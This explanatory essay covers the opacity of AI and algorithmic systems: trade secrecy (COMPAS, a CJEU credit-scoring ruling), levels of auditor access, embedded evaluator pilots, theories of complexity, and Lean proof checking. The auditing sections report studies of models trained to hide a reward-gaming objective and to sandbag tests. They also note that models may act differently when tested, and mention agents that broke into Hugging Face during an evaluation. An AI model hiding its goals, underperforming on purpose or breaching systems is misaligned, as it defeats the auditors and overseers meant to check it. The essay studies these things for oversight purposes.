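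This affected a public argument about race. The news organisation ProPublica had concluded that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants even after accounting for criminal history and sex. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion was invalid because the analysis assumed that age had a steady effect. (ProPublica's separate finding was that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label black defendants as high-risk.) Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was only an informal description. Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction, because only the company could compare it with the real formula.

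Rudin and colleagues contrast this with a rule that a computer found in the data. The rule predicts an arrest if a person is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. They do not recommend using the rule, but anyone who reads it can see that it treats young men and young women differently, and can argue about whether it should.

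Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says the barrier to reviewing COMPAS is legal, since any reviewer with statistical training could assess the method if given access. But Rost argues that for the most advanced AI models, even full access to the weights and training logs would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Why a formula may not be an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the difference between releasing a formula and explaining a decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her credit not good enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

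Dun & Bradstreet gave CK her score and told her that the company had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It refused to say more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same method over the surrounding year.

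*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling in CK's case, states that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. The company must explain the individual case, including how different data might have changed the result.

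Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only a formula with 40 factors. The formula would no longer be secret from her, but she might still have no idea why she had failed, even with an expert's help. The factors might interact in too many ways to work through in time, or the formula might consist of the weights of a neural network.

A company can also explain a decision without publishing its formula. It might tell CK that she would have passed with the same income and two more years at her address. The company could find this out by changing only the time at her address and running the assessment again, even if the assessment used a neural network that the company's engineers did not understand. CK would still have to trust that the company was telling the truth.

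The court's treatment of trade secrets partly addresses this problem of trust. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The authority or court can also compare the company's explanation with its formula, even if CK never sees the formula. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking and financial law, stresses that business secrecy is no reason to withhold the information from either body. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and datenschutz-notizen concludes that such a blanket rule is unlawful.

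### Four arguments for secrecy

The usual commercial argument for secrecy is that companies will not pay to develop a method if competitors can copy it. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting COMPAS could seem reasonable because it came from years of sociological research. But academics had published free models that predicted reoffending just as well, so courts did not need to accept secrecy to get an accurate score. By 2020 Northpointe was seeking a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention.

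The argument is stronger for withholding the weights of a leading AI model, which can cost a lot to train and very little to copy, than for withholding facts that would not help anyone copy the model, such as how often it fails a safety test.

Another argument for secrecy is that people who know how a system works will cheat it. A spammer who knows which words a filter blocks can choose others, and a tax fraudster who knows what triggers an inspection can stay just below the threshold. The risk depends on how easily people can change the inputs without changing what the system is meant to measure. A defendant can't change their age or erase a conviction to get a better score, but they could lie on the COMPAS questionnaire about how hard it is to find a job paying more than the minimum wage. The risk of cheating may justify keeping some questions or thresholds from the public, but it is a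 poor reason to keep them from a judge.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold other people's records. The list of scores the Austrian expert requested could have exposed the finances of people unconnected to CK's case, perhaps even with their names removed. But a formula for how much age counts contains nobody's records, so privacy is rarely a reason to keep it secret.

Security can justify secrecy when the information would help someone do harm. A report that explains how to make a model give instructions for a weapon should not be public before the company has fixed the fault. This doesn't automatically justify withholding the rest of the report, such as who ran the tests and what standard the model had to meet. Security arguments are also hard for outsiders to assess, because the evidence is often secret too. For this reason, and to protect commercial secrets, some companies show auditors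 confidential material without publishing it.

### What companies and governments disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that people build other products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition. The average score for 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers had made some criteria stricter, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies had become more secretive.

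IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition of the index. Stanford University (2025) attributes the pattern of scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM's result supports this by showing that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still sell AI models. A company with a more advanced model may have more to lose by disclosing as much.

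Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high transparency score. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, gives their scores as 32 and 26. Someone can download a model from either company and still not know what data went into it. If the company kept a record of the data, it could release that too.

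Governments can also be secretive about how they oversee AI. In 2026 the US administration wrote a voluntary framework under which it can review advanced AI models before their release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

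Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any of them. The framework is a seven-page Word document. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

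The public can't judge that claim from the government's list, which describes each record without revealing its contents. But people could read a seven-page document without understanding how neural networks work. US law allows a judge to examine the withheld records in private and order the government to release anything the exemptions don't cover.

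## Opacity caused by lack of access

The makers of a secret AI model can read every weight in it, while outsiders see only its replies. By contrast, nobody has a record of what every cell in a living person's brain is doing, so a judge could not obtain one by court order, as they could a seven-page government document. A neurologist would lack that record even if the person consented to every test and answered every question honestly.

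If everyone involved agreed to help, secrecy would end immediately, but lack of access would last until someone invented a better instrument. It might last for ever if the question concerned a past event that left no record. Sometimes secrecy causes the lack of access. A customer who uses a chatbot through a website can't inspect its weights because the company keeps them private, so the company's permission would remove both obstacles. Companies can also lack access to models they made. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the company can't see what it does.

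### Reading, altering, copying and resetting

An investigator with access to a system may be able to observe what happens inside it, alter parts of it, copy it, or reset it to an earlier state. Observing shows which internal events accompany a result, and altering parts of the system helps show which of those events cause it. Copying and resetting let the investigator repeat a test with only one thing changed.

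Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's age affected a language model's loan decision. The auditor can resubmit the application with a different age. The second run uses the same weights and retains nothing from the first. Many models' outputs are partly random, so the auditor should run each version many times, but this takes little compute. A human loan officer would remember the first application, and the auditor has no copy of the officer from before they read it.

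People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, which means training it further on their own examples, without letting them see its weights. Even an ordinary chatbot user can usually reset the model by starting a new conversation.

### What instruments can record in a living brain

The usual figure of about 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from a study of four dead men's brains. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain*, dissolved the brains into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in small samples of it. This method is good for counting neurons, but it can't show what any of them were doing.

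Instruments for measuring living brains lack either detail or coverage. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltage hundreds of times a second or more. It tracks rapid changes well, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, blurred by the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and locates activity much more precisely than EEG, but a typical measurement comes from a cube two or three millimetres across, which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons, and the blood response peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it.

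Electrodes inside the brain can record individual neurons as they fire. Placing them requires surgery, so doctors mostly do it in people who have a medical reason, such as severe epilepsy or paralysis. The implant that Neuralink first put in a person in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes. If each one recorded a different neuron, the implant would record about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons.

Researchers have even less ability to alter a living brain. A magnetic coil held against the head can briefly disrupt a patch of the brain's surface, and an implanted electrode can stimulate the tissue around it, but researchers cannot switch off whichever neuron they choose. They also cannot copy a brain or return it to the state it was in before they asked a question. By contrast, anyone who downloads Llama 3.1-8B can save every activation it computes, change any of its eight billion weights and then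 restore the original file.

### Levels of access for an auditor

Most auditors of commercial AI models have far less access than that. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described the possible levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and security, and added two categories of their own.

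Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. It gives an auditor the model's inputs and outputs plus some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access includes the ability to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when the auditor can run any test on the model's internals through the company's computers but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

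The table applies these levels to a model that assesses loan applications.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Do two applicants who differ only in sex get different answers? | Does the model fail badly on some application that nobody tried? |
| Grey-box, with probabilities only | How close did the model come to refusing someone it accepted? | Which activations tipped the decision? |
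| De facto white-box | Does suppressing certain activations change the decision? | Would the auditor get the same result on a computer the company doesn't control? |
| White-box | Does an unwanted behaviour return after a little more training, on the auditor's own computers? | Which past loans did the model learn from? |
| Training data and records | Did the company find a fault before release and ignore it? | How will the finished model treat a new application? |

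The last row describes a different kind of access from white-box access, not simply a higher level, because an auditor could have all the weights without any records, or all the records without the model.

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access mainly because it makes failures easier to find. An auditor might want to know whether a tiny change to a photograph could make a network misread it. A small colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With black-box access, the most direct method is to change one number slightly, run the network again, and repeat for every other number, which takes more than 150,000 runs. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how much a small change to each number would affect the output, using one forward and one backward pass through the network, as in training. More sophisticated black-box methods need fewer runs, but they only estimate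 these effects.

This advantage is smaller for language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive for these models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They argue that auditors should still be able to use both approaches, since each finds different failures. White-box searches often produce strings that look like nonsense and that a person would never think to try.

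Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. A finite number of black-box tests can't rule out a failure on some untested input unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Passing black-box tests would show only that the chatbot didn't pander in the conversations tested. With white-box access, the auditor could train a simple program to predict from the activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative. If the program did no better than chance, the model probably wouldn't be encoding the difference, and so couldn't pander to it. The strength of this evidence depends on the program, because a better one might find a signal that the first missed. If the program succeeded, that would be weaker evidence that the model panders, because a model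 may encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

Fine-tuning shows whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. The difference matters most for models whose weights are public or might leak, because other people could fine-tune them in the same way.

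### The case for black-box tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, and emphasises its advantages. Auditors can run the same test on models with completely different designs, query a model as often as they like, and test the actual system rather than a description of it. The company also reveals less information that could leak. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

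A black-box audit shows how a system behaved on the test, which may not be how it behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. These problems cast doubt on one advantage claimed in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice.

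Black-box tests have an advantage when the auditor tests the product that people use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that an evaluator who examines only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Better surrounding software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An auditor with access to all of a model's weights but none of this software could therefore underestimate what the product can do.

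### Giving access without giving away the model

Companies worry that auditors will leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors send tests to the company's computers, where the weights stay. Even then, the company has to be careful about which results it returns. If an input of 3 contributes 1.5 to a neuron's total, an auditor who sees both numbers can divide 1.5 by 3 to get the weight, 0.5. With enough such pairs, the auditor could reconstruct much of the model.

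Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks. These precedents make it hard to argue that white-box audits are inherently too risky. However, an auditor who uses secret information to find a fault may not be able to publish the evidence.

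Published weights avoid the problem of leaks, but they usually come without the training data, as with the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An outsider can examine every number in such a model and still not know whether it scored well on a test because the test's questions and answers were in its training data.

### An experiment with a hidden objective

Researchers can test the value of access by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's replies in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained a language model on made-up documents that described these biases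 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five. This suggests that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams who knew nothing about a model's objective had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send inputs and read outputs, and did not find it.

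The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns. Researchers can label each pattern by looking at the texts that trigger it. Some of the patterns responded to text about the biases of reward models, which helped the teams find the planted documents.

The result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only weakly. Just one team had black-box access, and it may have been less skilful or less lucky than the others. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. The data were also unusually helpful. A company that accidentally gives a model a bad objective probably won't have documents that describe the objective in plain English. Black-box methods also had some success in a follow-up,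 where researchers who already knew the answer got relevant information by having the model write the user's side of a conversation.

Later experiments had more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator various tools to find those behaviours. Some white-box tools helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that generated many different prompts. This may reflect the investigator's ability to use the white-box tools as much as the value of access.

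In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, some of which did this, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones underperformed, even with access to the models' internals. Fine-tuning the models was more useful than examining their internals. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

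### Access in 2026

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and limited documentation. These auditors usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while a company is still developing it or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, too early for tests of the final version to have caught the problem.

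In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help people do harm, so it wanted outside evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reported that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of Anthropic's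 own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Each organization has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

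Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

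Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Judging by the published terms, Transluce's access does fall short of that promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is a reason not to count Goodfire's work as an audit until it publishes findings that outsiders can use.

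OpenAI's terms also restrict what the assessors can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Mowshowitz quotes a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions limit its conclusions.

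### When only the auditor can see the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what greater access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report with a section on the risks of AI speeding up its own research. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read, and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

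METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

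A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR's access to the evidence made the facts less opaque to METR but not to Parliament, from which the evidence remained secret.

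The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on auditors' private judgment in this way. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop such standards. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and results that would not help a competitor. It is harder to apply to details of how a company trains its models faster, because publishing those could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. A parliamentary committee could read such details in confidence, but White's letter did not offer that.

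## Opacity caused by size and complexity

An auditor who can read every weight in a model may still not have time to work out what the model does with them. The obstacle is complexity, because each step is easy but there are too many to follow. Reading the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1-8B at one per second, without a break, would take about 250 years.

### Many parts and connected parts

A team of 250 people could read all of Llama's weights in about a year, but whether this would help depends on how the weights affect each other. A telephone directory with ten million entries is also too long for one person to read, but its entries don't affect each other. Someone who wants one number can ignore the rest, and a team can check the whole directory by dividing up the pages.

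Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on 20 yes-or-no facts. If each fact adds a fixed number of points, a list of 20 numbers describes the whole system. If the effect of each fact can depend on all the others, the bank may need a separate score for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A twenty-first fact would add one number to the simple list but double the number of combinations. Both systems use the same facts, so the difference in size comes entirely from how the facts interact.

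### Søgaard's test for what makes a model opaque

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, proposed a way to find out which properties of neural networks make them opaque. Researchers would add one property of neural networks to a model that people agree is transparent, such as a small decision tree, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a neural network instead could miss a real cause, because other properties might keep the network opaque. Søgaard compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would not make the book easy to read, even though their length contributed to the difficulty.

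Søgaard applies the test to two kinds of opacity. A network is "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs produce its outputs. It is "training-opaque" if they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. A doctor could likewise explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

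One of Søgaard's transparent models is a tree that sorts red and blue boxes and cylinders into two groups, 1 and 0:

- Is it red?
  - If yes, is it a cylinder? Answer 1 for yes and 0 for no.
  - If no, is it a cylinder? Answer 0 for yes and 1 for no.

In a small tree, it is easy to see that red cylinders and blue boxes get a 1. But adding a yes-or-no question to every path doubles the number of endings, so a tree that asks 20 questions on each path has 1,048,576 endings. Reading them at one per second would take about 12 days without a break, and the reader would forget most of them.

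A single decision by the large tree can still be explained, because each object passes through only 20 questions. If the tree were deciding loans, a rejected applicant might need only those 20 answers. A regulator asking whether an applicant's sex ever changed the result would have a much harder job, because that question concerns every path through the tree. Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity concerns general questions like the regulator's.

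Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of neural networks.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly instead of being yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output does not change in proportion to its input | No | No |
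| Instrumentality | Its internal parts have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

Søgaard's argument about size uses a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that can sort film reviews by counting how often each word appears in positive and negative ones. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the result by saying that the four outweighed the two. As reviews get longer, so do the explanations, until nobody can keep all the words in mind. But each number in the program is easy to trace to the data because it comes from a count. A huge Naive Bayes classifier can therefore be inference-opaque without being training-opaque.

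Continuity and nonlinearity do not by themselves make a model opaque, because small, transparent models can have them too. A decision tree that sorts people by whether they are over six feet tall uses a continuous measurement, and a tax system that charges a higher rate above a certain income is nonlinear, but people can understand both.

Søgaard treats instrumentality similarly. A unit inside a network combines several inputs into one number, but physicists do this too when they multiply volume by density to get mass. This is the least convincing of the five verdicts, because physicists have a concept of mass, while a unit in a trained network may combine its inputs in a way that matches no concept anyone has. Søgaard found no small inference-opaque models in the literature and suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that there are none. The small network that adds numbers as on a clock face looks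 like a counterexample, since for a time nobody could explain it. The test is good at detecting complexity, but it can easily fail to detect that a theory is missing, because it starts with models whose parts people already understand.

Incrementality matters because the order of the training data can change the result. The earlier network had a single weight *w*, which started at 1 and learned from an input of 2 with a right answer of 6. A second training example could have an input of 1 and a right answer of 1. If the network trains on the original example first, *w* rises to 2.6 and then falls to 2.28. In the reverse order, *w* stays at 1 and then rises to 2.6.

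Søgaard argues that a model's training history cannot affect its inference-opacity. A random number generator could, by chance, produce the same weights as training did. The two networks would be identical, so they would be equally hard to follow.

According to Søgaard, even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because it learns from its data in a random order that nobody stores. But this opacity is a lack of access to the past. A company that saved the starting weights, the data and the order of the data could replay the training. That might remove the opacity for a small network, but with a billion weights and a million batches of data, the replay would contain a million billion changes to individual weights, and complexity would again be the obstacle.

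### When a large system has a short description

The main objection to Søgaard's claim about size is that some huge systems are easy to describe. The small tree gives a 1 to objects that are both red and cylindrical or neither, which means objects with an even number of the two features. A tree that applied the same rule to 20 features would have over a million endings, but anyone who knew the rule could predict every answer.

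Søgaard partly anticipates this by pointing out that many problems have no short solution. A counting argument supports this. The endings of the large tree can be assigned 0s and 1s in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The number of different texts that fit on a page of 3,000 characters, using 100 symbols, has only about 6,000 digits. Almost none of the possible trees can therefore have an exact one-page description.

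However, people train trees and networks on data that contain patterns rather than picking them at random, so the results may be much more regular than the counting argument suggests. Size makes a system opaque only when nobody has a short description that answers the question.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn about the world from a complex model without following its details. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places two kinds of coin on a grid. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. By the time every coin has settled, the two kinds have separated. Nobody has to trace each coin to learn that fairly mild preferences could divide a neighbourhood. The model alone doesn't show that they actually do, and Sullivan thinks a lack of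 evidence connecting a model to the world is a bigger barrier to understanding than the model's complexity.

But explaining why one particular coin ended up in a corner would require tracing the moves. Schelling also knew the rule because he wrote it, whereas an auditor of a neural network has to discover any such rule and then check that the network follows it.

An approximate description is often easier to find than an exact one. Søgaard compares this to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. Researchers have removed 95% of the weights from some networks with little loss of performance, but doing the same to Llama 3.1-8B would still leave 400 million weights. Simpler descriptions can also hide rare failures. A rule that correctly predicted 99.9% of the large tree's endings would be wrong about more than 1,000 of them, and those might be the ones an auditor most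 needs to find.

### Why training is hard to follow

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training, and of the patterns that appear as they change. This is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns how the data produced the final weights. It also includes, for example, not understanding why training was slow or why it never converged on a good solution.

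Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather. One is feedback between the weights. For example, a network might multiply its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the right answer for an input of 1 might be 6. If *w*₁ is 1, training raises it when *w*₂ is 2, because the prediction is too low, but lowers it when *w*₂ is 8, because the prediction is too high. The direction in which *w*₁ should move therefore depends on *w*₂. In a large network, the change to each weight can depend on billions of others, which are all changing too.

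Training is also sensitive to how it starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula that biologists use to model populations, in which each number *x* is replaced by 4*x*(1 − *x*). Ten steps from 0.51 lead to about 0.53, while ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can follow the calculations, but few people could guess the results. In one image-recognition experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned successfully with one method of choosing its random starting weights and failed with another that differed in a single setting. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that it is debatable whether this counts as a small change.

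The third feature is sensitivity to the training data. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The change reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. A researcher who looked through the training images would have had no warning of this.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is due neither to a lack of access nor to people's cognitive limits. They are right about access, since the researchers who train a network can have its code, its data and a record of every weight at every step. Their claim about cognitive limits is less convincing. On their account, researchers understand training, in a practical sense, if they can foresee its broad results without an exact calculation, and whether researchers can do this depends partly on their cognitive limits.

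Stein and Raidl also suspect that some of this opacity can never be removed, because a network without these features would not learn in the same way. But they suggest that researchers might make progress by describing training in less detail. Ecologists, for example, cannot follow every hunt in a forest, but they have equations for how predator and prey populations rise and fall. Similar equations describing the training of large networks would make it less opaque without making it simpler.

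### Checking a proof without following it

Sometimes people can bypass complexity. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The solution shows that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is about 165 pages long, but the theorem takes only a few lines to state.

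OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms by fixed rules. This check requires no knowledge of fluids, and a longer proof takes more time to check but is no more difficult.

Translating proofs into Lean used to take a lot of work. An old estimate put it at 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, and calculates from this that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model translated and checked it in 17 hours. The first figure measures labour and the second elapsed time, so they are not strictly comparable, but the saving is still very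 large.

Someone who doubts a Lean proof can check it with Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that takes one file containing the theorem's statement and another containing the same statement with a proof. Comparator confirms that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, people who are satisfied with the statement do not have to read or trust any of the proof code.

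They do have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, and the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

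A release note from Lean (2026) adds that an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but had a different one that an attacker could have exploited at the same time. Several teams have now written their own kernels, and slides from Lean (2026) point out that any disagreement between them reveals a mistake. Checking a few small programs thoroughly is much easier than checking every long proof by hand, and it benefits every later proof.

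A successful check shows that a theorem is true but does not explain why. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a result before they have written it up in a form people can understand. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced several new results and listed them by how "digested" they were. An undigested proof may be opaque to a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem holds, even though the theorem is no longer in doubt.

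### Why the checker needs an exact statement

This method depends on someone stating exactly what the computer should check. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. OpenAI proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Those proofs do not show what happens without an outside force. Tao posted in November about a result on that question by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster.

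A checker can also accept a correct proof of something useless. Comparator's documentation gives an example about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. Suppose a challenge asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the solver's choice. The challenge's author expects the solver to choose "true" or "false". But the solver could choose the hypothesis itself and prove only that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel would accept this, so the documentation recommends having another verifier, possibly a person, check such answers.

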